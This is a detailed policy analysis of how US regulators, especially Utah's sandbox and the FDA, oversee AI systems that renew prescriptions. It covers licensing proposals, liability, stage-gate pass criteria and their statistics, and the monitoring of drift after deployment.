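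The FDA states that its paper is not guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Comments closed on 19 October, and a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency's work would inform future guidance. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. It also points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, or how much evidence each part of the grid requires.

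In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Yet Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two statements may be compatible, because UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol controls what happens clinically.

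### What Utah's waiver suspends

In a regulatory sandbox, officials relax certain rules for a company for a limited time and study the results. Utah uses one for Doctronic. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that the state waives or adapts licensing, scope-of-practice and telehealth prescribing rules that assume a human prescriber. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies.

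The waiver is narrower than "Utah has legalised AI prescribing" suggests. The contract between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets these terms:

| Matter | Effect of the agreement |
|---|---|
| State rules listed in the contract | Suspended or changed for Doctronic only |
| Federal law and all other state and local law | Still apply |
| Permits from other agencies | Doctronic has to obtain its own |
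| Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws | Unchanged |
| Patients' right to sue Doctronic | Unchanged |
| Claims against the Office or the licensing division over Doctronic's work | Doctronic has to cover the cost |

Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, and the suspended rules then apply again. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the Office can grant two extensions of 12 months each.

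A sandbox has no standard level of proof comparable to that of a device route. Applicants propose safety benchmarks, and regulators approve them after clinicians review the proposal. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objects in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that companies in effect define their own tests, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance after launch. He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before starting.

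The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that no company sets its own benchmarks, since regulators have to agree to them. This answers the complaint about who decides but not the one about timing, because Doctronic's main published study before launch covered urgent-care consultations, not refills. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which the state had not consulted, called for the programme's suspension. The Office now involves a working group from the board and says new proposals will also go to outside technical evaluators.

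### The unsettled federal question

Federal law clearly still applies in Utah. The dispute is about what it requires of Doctronic.

US law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. Doctronic might qualify for this exclusion while a physician approves every renewal, but that becomes much harder to argue once the AI sends renewals straight to a pharmacy. Bressman concludes that the use meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. According to a New England Journal of Medicine article quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, the chatbot "should probably be considered a device".

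Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But federal rules still apply to the tools doctors use. A radiologist's state licence, for example, doesn't exempt the X-ray machine from FDA rules. The state's argument works only if the AI is more like the radiologist than the machine, and no court or federal agency has settled whether it is. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

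Federal law also requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to give the drug. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI qualify if both its state and the FDA authorised it. The bill had not left committee by April 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Bressman takes it as a sign that current law is at best unsettled on whether an AI can prescribe. In Utah, the AI's prescriptions all go out under a licensed physician's name, which probably helps with the prescribing rule but doesn't affect whether the software is a device.

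For now, the result depends on whether the FDA acts. The agency does not grant permission by staying silent, and a future administration could view the same product differently. A clinic that plans to join such a pilot should ask the company for any correspondence with the FDA and a written legal opinion, and should plan how patients would get their drugs if the service had to stop.

### Three proposals for a licence

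Some researchers want to avoid the argument over devices by treating AI more like a clinician. In November 2025, Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed a licence for generative AI in JAMA Internal Medicine. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would pass tests of defined competences, then work under supervision in approved health systems, much like a resident. It would receive a licence for stated functions, patients and degrees of autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow and could later withdraw permission. The AI would take updated tests every year.

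Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar framework in JAMA in April 2026 for AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review its cases until it had treated a set number of patients. The resulting licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not prescribe alone.

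The Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* comes from a think tank that favours wider use of AI, and many state bills follow its template. It would license the company that runs the service. Each licence has a class and an autonomy level:

- Class A covers clinical services that don't rely on FDA authorisation, class B covers products the FDA has authorised, and class C covers coaching, monitoring and other support without diagnosis.
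- Level L0 is for exempt tools whose makers want a licence anyway. L1 covers advice in critical or urgent conditions, L2 covers AI that acts under human supervision, and L3 covers AI that acts alone.

The hypothetical lisinopril service would need class A with L2 while a physician supervised it, and L3 to act alone. Every company would start with a provisional licence lasting up to two years. To qualify for L3 or a full licence, the AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician on published benchmarks.

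A state board would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the plan needed a full ethics review. If the board missed the deadline, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days. Deadlines are a fair response to slow regulators, but this one would let the company's sworn statement replace the board's judgement of safety for long enough to send every patient a three-month supply of a drug.

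| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would judge | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and states | A new federal office | An 11-member state board |
| Main test | Competence tests and supervised practice | Human licensing exams and supervised practice | Benchmarks and data from the provisional period |
| Repeat check | Yearly | Licence renewal every one or two years | Yearly performance report |

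### Objections to licensing

The proposals disagree about who is fit to judge an AI doctor. Bergman wants one federal standard that binds the states, which would regulate supervision, enforcement and scope of practice but not clinical competence. Cicero's board would include one physician, one nurse, one pharmacist and four experts in fields such as technology, and the governor could dismiss any member without cause. To pass a rule that significantly restricted what the AI may do, the board would need a two-thirds vote and substantial evidence of a safety risk. Adam Meier, Cicero's health policy director, says opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Even if he is right about motives, the burden of proof matters because a board may have little evidence about a new system that nobody has used yet.

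The FDA itself could judge competence, and its discussion paper cites the Bergman framework. But some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

Exams are a weak test in any case. Bressman writes that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can answer test questions well and still invent facts or agree too readily with a patient. This directly challenges Bergman's first hurdle, although his supervised period would catch some of these faults. An AI could correctly answer an exam question about whether lisinopril raises potassium and still fail to notice that a patient's potassium result is missing.

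Software can also change much faster than a doctor's skills do. A company can replace its model overnight, so a yearly test could leave an untested version in use for months. A licence, like a safety case, should therefore name the version it covers and specify which changes require a new test. The Cicero bill would at least require companies to keep a copy of every version for two years, so that investigators could replay a decision. In states where patients have longer than that to sue, the copy might be gone before the case reaches court.

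Discipline also works differently for an AI. When a board suspends a doctor, other doctors can usually absorb the patients. Suspending an AI that serves 100,000 people would cut them all off at once, which gives a regulator a strong reason to hesitate. Cicero's requirement for a continuity plan addresses part of this problem well, and sandboxes should copy it.

### Who accepts the risk, signs and pays

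A permit doesn't determine who is answerable for a particular mistake. In October 2026, provider groups urged the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers can best evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Bressman and colleagues propose that the supervising clinician and the institution be liable under a restricted licence or for higher-risk functions, and that the developer gradually become liable as the AI gains autonomy in lower-risk ones.

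The principle is sound because it puts liability on whoever controls the decision, but it is hardest to apply to review after release. Utah requires each prescription to carry the name and licence of a physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol set for the AI. If Doctronic reaches its final phase, physicians will review 5–10% of renewals, so at least 90% will carry the name of a physician who never saw the case. A physician should accept that role only with access to the error data, the power to stop the service and insurance that covers the role.

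A bounded design settles these questions before the first patient. For the lisinopril service, the document could assign them like this:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the remaining risk | The medical director, by signature | Some pregnancies will come to light only after approval |
| Prescribing | A named physician who approved the protocol and can suspend it | The protocol allowed renewals with an old potassium result |
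| Taking hand-overs | The duty physician, with the clinic responsible for cover | A patient waited all weekend |
| Software faults | The developer | An update made the AI ignore missing results |
| Compensating the patient | The clinic's insurer first, which can then recover money from the developer | A patient had a cardiac arrest after a wrong approval |

The last row means that an injured patient doesn't have to work out whether the model, the protocol or the weekend rota was at fault. "Accepting the risk" here means taking responsibility for the decision to proceed. The medical director can't accept the risk on the patient's behalf, and a signature doesn't take away the patient's right to sue.

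Utah requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Cicero suggests coverage similar to a human specialist's, such as $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, plus a bond of at least $50,000. That may be far too little, since one software fault can injure many patients at once and three claims at the limit would exhaust the policy. Cicero would also limit damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. Patients would then have less protection when the AI's safety is least certain.

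New EU product-liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient will be able to claim against the maker of a defective system without proving negligence, but will generally still have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

### The dispute over Doctronic's terms

Doctronic's contract with Utah left patients' legal remedies intact, but the company's terms of service tried to limit them. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to several passages. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

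Denying a relationship matters because a malpractice claim normally depends on the duty a clinician owes a patient. Without that duty, a court might never consider whether the renewal was careless. If a court enforced the cap, even a patient who won could recover only $200 toward an $80,000 hospital bill after a bad apixaban renewal. US courts often refuse to enforce such waivers for medical care, but a patient who reads one may never call a lawyer.

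The Office reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause without a replacement, removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and lifting the cap for claims about those renewals. This seems right, because a company that tells the state its AI is practising medicine, and so is not a device, can't consistently tell patients that nobody is practising medicine on them.

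The Office now says in its published answers that its agreements prohibit companies from "broadly" disclaiming liability for medical harm. The answers don't define "broadly", and their list of changes to Doctronic's contract doesn't mention the terms of service.

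## Releasing authority in stages and judging when to move on

A permit rarely lets an AI decide alone from the first day. In three of Utah's pilots, physicians start by approving every AI decision before it takes effect. In the next stage they review every decision after it takes effect, and in the last they review only a sample. This limits how many patients a mistake can affect while there is little evidence about the AI. Somebody has to judge when the evidence is good enough to move to the next stage, and Utah's published pass marks rely mostly on how often physicians agree with the AI.

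### What changes at each stage

Suppose 1% of the renewals an AI approves are dangerous and reviewers catch 60% of those. If they review before release, 4 dangerous renewals in every 1,000 approved still reach patients, compared with all 10 if they review afterward. A clean record in the first stage therefore doesn't show that the next stage will be safe, because reviewers were removing some of the errors. The clinic needs to know what the AI decided before anyone corrected it.

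Reviewing a decision after its release protects patients only if staff can still reverse it in time. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, physicians will do these reviews daily at Nolla Health, whose AI treats acne. Doctronic's contract sets no deadline for review. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, says the review happens "soon after the prescription is issued". For apixaban, "soon" should mean hours, because a patient could take the first tablet that evening.

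Sampling saves most of the reviewers' time but misses most individual errors, so a clinic should move to it only if it is willing to accept the AI's error rate with almost no correction. The sample can still show that the AI has become less reliable, usually after a delay.

### The gates in three pilots

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 250 patients in the contract; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
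| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the contract | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Full review after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the contract | Over 99% | No figure published |
| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

Nolla's 95% figure comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which applies it to pilots whose AI diagnoses and starts treatment. The Office requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage and expects evidence from "hundreds of cases", whereas ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician and 100 patients. Readers can check the Nolla agreement to see which version it contains.

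The Doctronic figure of 250 has also changed. In the contract that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025, it refers to patients. In its later published answers, the Office describes the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total and says that each medication group must now reach 250 separately. The Office must also approve moving a group to the next phase.

Requiring 250 prescriptions for each medication group is an improvement, because under the old rule 250 renewals of allergy tablets and vitamins could have moved blood thinners to the next phase. The Office doesn't define "medication group", but if it means the classes in the contract's drug list, there are at least nine, so the whole list would need at least 2,250 prescriptions.

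A group of drugs can still advance on renewals of its easiest drug alone. The contract puts aspirin in the same group as apixaban and rivaroxaban, so 250 aspirin renewals could qualify all three. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also overstates the evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 80 people account for 250 renewals, the evidence covers only 80 medical histories. A stricter rule would require a minimum number of patients for each higher-risk drug.

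Accounts also differ on how much physicians review in Doctronic's second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. The contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the Office's list of contract changes doesn't alter this, so Doctronic should be held to full review. The Office doesn't say whether the 1,000-patient requirement now applies to each medication group as well.

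### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians who work for Doctronic reviewed both kinds of decision:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Recommended renewals that the first physician endorsed | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that either of two physicians endorsed | 97% |
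| Escalations that the physician thought appropriate | 69% |
| Escalations that the physician thought overly cautious | 31% |

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the 9% of recommendations they didn't endorse. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary.

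Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have approved about two that neither physician endorsed on the information available. It also escalated about nine that a physician would have handled without concern. If Doctronic received 1,000 requests a month and released the AI's approvals without prior review, it would send out about 22 renewals a month that two physicians would have held back. A 10% sample would include about two of them.

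Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The sample size greatly affects how precise the percentages are. If the AI recommended 100 renewals and the first physician endorsed 91, the true endorsement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. With 1,000 recommendations and the same share endorsed, the range would narrow to about 89–93%.

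The 97% agreement rate is also generous, because the second physician saw only the cases to which the first had objected and so could raise the rate but never lower it. If the second physician had read every recommendation and had also objected to 9% of them, including the 3% to which both objected, at least one physician would have objected in 15% of cases, and both would have endorsed only 85%. When reviewers disagree this often, approval by one of them is weak evidence that a renewal is right. The Office's requirement that two physicians approve each prescription in pilots like Nolla's is therefore a better design.

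The overly cautious escalations are less worrying, since they mainly take up physicians' time. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A tuned version might well be better, but the existing results would no longer apply to it. Doctronic should at least rerun the past cases through the new version and look especially at the requests the old version was right to escalate.

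Doctronic's agreement gives the company some reason to have its AI escalate fewer requests, because one benchmark for the first phase is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves. The Office says companies gain nothing under its agreements by escalating less. It could make that true of Doctronic's agreement by reporting the approval rate without treating it as a benchmark.

Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that the state had started an independent review. The Office's published answers describe its arrangements for outside auditing but give no results. The pilot was still in its first phase in early November 2026, when Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was authorising every request.

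### How much a pass proves

Legion's first gate, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes it, requires agreement of more than 98% over 250 requests. With five disagreements the rate is exactly 98%, so Legion can have at most four. The same calculation for the other published gates gives these limits:

| Gate | Most disagreements allowed | Agreement at that limit | Plausible true rate (95% interval) |
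|---|---|---|---|
| Legion, 250 requests | 4 | 98.4% | 96.0–99.6% |
| Legion, 1,000 requests | 9 | 99.1% | 98.3–99.6% |
| Nolla, if judged on 100 cases | 5 | 95.0% | 88.7–98.4% |

A company can therefore pass Legion's first gate even if physicians would disagree with its AI in 4% of cases over the long run. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97%, which is below the standard, has about a 13% chance of passing. One with a true rate of 99% has about an 11% chance of failing.

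To be 95% confident that the true agreement rate is above 98%, the state could allow only one disagreement in 250 requests. To be equally confident that it is above 99%, the state could allow four in 1,000. Many good systems would fail under these limits, so a regulator that adopts them should probably ask for more cases.

Repeated attempts weaken a gate further. If the AI with a true rate of 97% gets three separate attempts of 250 requests each, its chance of passing at least once rises to about a third. The Office rightly says that missing a benchmark stops the advance, but it should also state what a company must change before trying again.

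Doctronic's results would fail Legion's first gate by a wide margin. At 91% agreement, 250 recommendations would produce 22 or 23 disagreements, and Legion is allowed only four. Even at 97% there would be seven or eight. Chance could explain the 91% only if it was measured on fewer than about 40 recommendations.

This doesn't show that Doctronic's AI is worse than Legion's, which renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs, a much narrower range. The state's summary also doesn't define "agreement". If a request for a laboratory result doesn't count as disagreement, Doctronic's rate could be much higher. If escalations count as well as approvals, its rate falls to about 85%, because physicians thought almost a third of the escalations were unnecessary. A gate should specify whether requests for more information and escalations count, and whose opinion decides when two physicians differ.

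Nolla's company-reported figure, more than 96% agreement with its treatment recommendations, has the same problem. It is above the 95% gate, but ASCO AI in Oncology doesn't give the number of cases or define agreement. If there were four disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate could be as low as 90%.

### Why agreement is not safety

When unsafe requests are rare, an AI that approves everything can pass an agreement test, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. With four unsafe requests among Legion's first 250, it would score 98.4% and pass.

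Real physicians may also agree with a dangerous approval because they see only what the AI collected. The 97% in Doctronic's results refers to renewals that looked appropriate given that information. Approving a renewal for the patient with dangerously high potassium would count as an agreement, because the test result is in a hospital record that the AI can't open.

The reviewer may share the AI's mistake for other reasons. Both may follow a guideline that doesn't suit the patient, or the reviewer may defer to the AI through automation bias. After release, objecting takes more effort, since it means phoning a patient who may already have taken the drug, so agreement may rise even if the AI hasn't improved. Legion's requirement rises to 99% at this point, and may be easier to meet than it looks.

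Doctronic's reviewers also work for the company whose progress depends on their answers. Even if they are honest, the company controls how many cases they get and how long they have. The contract protects physicians who act only as the named prescriber from certain disciplinary action, provided they don't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. A reviewer who phones the patient to clear up a doubt seems to lose this protection, which may discourage calls that could show the AI was wrong.

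The state also considers how serious the disagreements between the AI and the reviewer are. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to rate them. The ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Rating severity is a good idea because one missed brain haemorrhage matters more than 20 unnecessary blood tests. However, the ratings don't cover mistakes that the AI and the reviewer both make, because these don't produce a disagreement.

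The Office also said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who got a 90-day supply in the third month would still have had most of the tablets left. The contract requires Doctronic to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but not to contact patients and ask. A patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell Doctronic, and the hospital may not know that an AI renewed the drug.

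Later benchmarks in the contract don't fill this gap. The second phase adds a measure of how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds measures of patient satisfaction and speed. Clinical outcomes appear in an annual review during the third phase. That review could easily come after the pilot's first 12-month term ends.

"No missed hard stops", part of the gate for pilots like Nolla's, is closer to a safety test. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always prevent a prescription, so a miss is a clear failure. But if only three of the first 100 patients have such a condition, catching all three is weak evidence, because the AI's true miss rate could still be above 60%. The company would have to add test patients for each hard stop, including some who mention the condition only in passing.

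### The call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in a letter to the Office on 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the pilot only after it was live, and they objected to treating refills as routine. In their view, every refill is a chance to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

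The state refused the next day. It pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. It argued that the pilot was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". The state kept the power to change or cancel the pilot and invited the board to examine agreement and escalation rates. It also complained that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

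The state's decision not to suspend the pilot was reasonable for the first phase, when the AI couldn't issue renewals on its own. Suspension would also have stopped the collection of evidence. But the claim that the pilot was already safe depends on the reviewers catching errors, and in its reply the state cites no test of whether they do. Nor does the state address the board's concern about what happens once review before release ends. It promises that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety", but doesn't specify what result would count.

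The American College of Physicians made the same distinction in a joint letter to the board's chair. It acknowledged that physicians were reviewing renewals in the current phase, but was concerned by any plan to let an AI approve them without a physician reviewing them at the time of approval. It added that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition. An agreement rate doesn't measure how often physicians notice this, because a renewal can be correct even when the patient needs an appointment for something else.

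Supporters can reply that many patients don't get this careful reassessment now, as the Office argued in the dispute over health records. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) argues that the pilot deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal, because cost and distance keep many patients from seeing a physician and many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little. Mello also expected the pilot to move "swiftly" from physician review to autonomy at scale, but after ten months physicians were still approving every renewal.

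Keeping the review mainly takes up physicians' time and causes some delay, since patients can still renew through Doctronic during the first phase. Delays could still harm some patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that about 125,000 US deaths a year are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. The Office has no strong evidence on benefits yet, because it scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It could start measuring earlier by using pharmacy data to count the days that patients go without their medicines. If patients are already getting them on time, there is less reason to end the review soon.

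### Common standards and outside evaluators

Bressman objects to launching first and studying performance later, and wants common standards that an AI must meet before deployment. The three sets of gates in Utah support part of this criticism. Legion and Doctronic both renew antidepressants, yet only Legion's gates have a published number. Nolla's AI has the most authority but the lowest agreement threshold. The low threshold may be justified, because Nolla's skin treatments carry less risk than apixaban and two physicians must approve each prescription. The state should publish its reasons so that the next applicant can't simply ask for the easiest gate.

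Bressman's alternative is also limited, because tests before launch can't show how often Utah pharmacists will query a renewal or how quickly a physician will respond. They can expose an AI that invents facts or gives in to a persistent patient, but some of the evidence has to come from supervised use. Still, Doctronic could have tested its AI on past refill requests, including unsafe ones, before the first patient used it.

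The state has since changed how it runs the pilots. Besides counting by medication group, it now meets regularly with a working group from the medical board and will send new proposals to outside evaluators for clinical and technical checks. This wider programme launched in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the Office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test AI tools and report back.

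These changes answer much of the board's complaint about being left out, and part of the call for independent evaluation that TechRepublic attributes to an analysis in JAMA Health Forum. They don't yet solve the problem of missing information. The Office says independent auditors and academic health organisations review decision logs with patients' identities removed. An auditor with only the log sees the same facts as the AI and can't look up the potassium result at the hospital. For at least a sample of consenting patients, the auditor needs the full medical record and a way to find out what happened to the patient.

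### A stage-gate template

A stage gate needs a written statement of its pass criteria, stop criteria and decision-makers before the first case. The example below is for the invented lisinopril service. In it, outside physicians with access to the full record judge whether each approval was right, without seeing the AI's answer or the clinic reviewer's.

| What to check | To end approval in advance | To end full review afterwards |
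|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | At most 1 wrong approval in 250, and none dangerous | No wrong approvals in 3,000 |
| Planted unsafe requests | The AI hands over all 200 | The current version hands over a new set of 200 |
| Reviewers | They catch at least 9 in 10 planted errors | They still do, at the speed they now work |
| Recall | In drills, staff reach patients before the first dose | Staff did so for every real recall |
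| Outcomes | Phone calls after 30 days find no serious harm from a renewal | Calls after 90 days find none either |

The figure of 3,000 cases comes from the service's safety claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 approvals are wrong. A review of 1,000 cases, the length of Legion's and Doctronic's second phase, is too short to support that claim even if it finds no errors. A clinic that can't wait for 3,000 cases should openly make a weaker claim and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The clinic should also set the number of cases in advance, so that nobody can stop the review early because the results look good. If the AI fails, the clinic has to record the cause, fix it and start again with new cases.

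The stop criteria need the same precision. In the pilots for Nolla and Expect Fitness, which offers physical therapy, companies must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then loses its authority to act alone, and physicians review everything again. This is a good rule because it restricts the AI without anyone having to argue for it first. Doctronic's contract lets the Office cancel the pilot at any time or demand a plan to fix a problem, but it does not automatically restore review before release.

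The lisinopril service would return to approval in advance after any of these events:

- A patient suffers serious harm that a renewal may have caused, even if the cause is still uncertain.
- The AI approves a request despite a hard stop, such as a missing potassium result.
- Outside physicians find two wrong approvals among 100 consecutive renewals, which would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 1 in 1,000.
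- Reviews fall more than a day behind.

Stopping the AI should be easier than restarting it. Any duty physician should be able to stop it without anyone else's approval, and a pharmacist who sees a dangerous prescription renewal should be able to trigger an immediate check. Restarting the AI, or moving it to the next stage, should need signatures from the medical director and an outside physician whose pay doesn't depend on the decision, as well as the regulator's approval where the permit requires it. The developer should supply data and explain failures but have no vote.

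After a clinic stops AI renewals, patients still have tablets that the AI approved. The clinic therefore needs a list of all renewals since the last satisfactory check, enough staff to review them, and a physician who can replace a prescription the same day, so that nobody told to stop taking a drug goes without treatment.

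## Watching the system in use and controlling changes to it

A service that has passed its last release gate can still become unsafe, because its patients, the care around it and its software all change. The clinic has to test the changes it chooses to make and monitor the service for any others.

### What to measure

For the invented lisinopril service, a monthly report might cover these measures:

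| Measure | What to count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cases outside the boundary | Requests the software turned away, and approvals that a later check finds it should have turned away | The second number should be zero |
| Hand-overs | Share of requests, split by trigger | A fall can be as worrying as a rise |
| Waiting time | Hours until a clinician decides, and patients who ran out of tablets | A hand-over that nobody answers protects no one |
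| Overrides | Decisions that a physician or pharmacist reversed, and who was right | Shows errors, but only the visible ones |
| Complaints | Complaints from patients and pharmacists, and requests that patients abandoned | Some patients leave without complaining |
| Delayed harm | Hospital visits, deaths and dangerous test results in the 90 days after a renewal | The harm may come long after the decision |
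| Patient groups | All of the above by age, sex, language and area | A good average can hide a badly served group |

The longest waits matter more than the average. If 95 of 100 hand-overs take two hours and the other five take 70 hours over a weekend, the average is only 5.4 hours.

Small groups are hard to monitor. Suppose 5% of the service's 10,000 yearly requests come from patients who need an interpreter, and the share of wrong decisions in this group doubles from 1% to 2%. That adds about five errors a year, too few to notice in monthly figures. The clinic would have to pool a year's data or run extra test cases for that group.

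Each measure also needs a threshold at which a named person acts. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose a control layer in which repeated overrides, falling performance, bias against a group or a safety event can lead to restriction, suspension or new validation. They haven't tested it in a clinic. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

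### Drift, and a chart that can detect it

Drift can start with the patients, for example if a new retirement home brings in many people over 80. It can come from medical practice, if local doctors begin to prescribe another drug that raises potassium. It can also come from the records, if a laboratory switches its kidney test from µmol/L to mg/dL. The numbers become 88 times smaller, and software that ignores the units will mistake failing kidneys for healthy ones. AI tools that write clinical notes can also cause drift, because their mistakes enter the record that the AI physician reads.

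A model can drift and get worse while the computer's processor and memory readings stay normal, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. They reviewed 44 studies of AI in use across many sectors and found that monitoring rarely connects to a person accountable for the result.

A control chart helps to separate a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose the lisinopril service gets 200 requests a week and, over a long stable period, hands over 15% of them, or 30 a week. By chance alone, the weekly count varies with a standard deviation of:

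√(200 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 5

The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, here 15 and 45. Chance alone would take the count outside them in only about 3 weeks in 1,000. Now suppose that, after week 4, an app update pre-selects "no" for the question about fainting:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
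| Hand-overs | 31 | 27 | 34 | 32 | 24 | 20 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 21 | 22 | 19 |

Every count is inside the limits. But a common second rule treats eight results in a row on the same side of the average as a signal, and week 12 is the eighth in a row below 30. By then, the service has handed over 172 cases since the update instead of about 240.

The chart doesn't show whether the drop in hand-overs is bad, since a better link to the laboratory would also reduce them. Counting hand-overs separately for each trigger would probably make this clear, because those for fainting would have almost disappeared.

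Weekly counts are poor at revealing changes in the rate of rare events. If 1 approval in 1,000 is dangerous, the service produces about one dangerous approval every six weeks, and most weekly counts will be zero even if the rate doubles. The clinic can instead count the approvals between one error and the next, or keep a running total that rises when errors exceed the expected number.

A chart based on the service's own history also can't reveal a fault present from the first day. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) therefore recommends an outside comparison during early use, ideally with similar patients whom humans are treating at the same time.

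### Harm that nobody reports

Hospitals usually learn about safety problems when staff file a report. Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with dangerously high potassium. The staff see lisinopril on the medication list, recognise a known side effect and treat it. They have no reason to suspect that an AI was involved, so they don't report it. If the same software fault sends ten patients to four hospitals, each hospital sees two or three cases that look like ordinary side effects.

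*Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) covers a Duke University event at which Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation at Duke Health, said there is still no standard way to detect that AI contributed to an incident. Patients and staff may not know that an AI was involved, and many hospitals can't link an incident to a particular system. Duke alone manages more than 100 algorithms.

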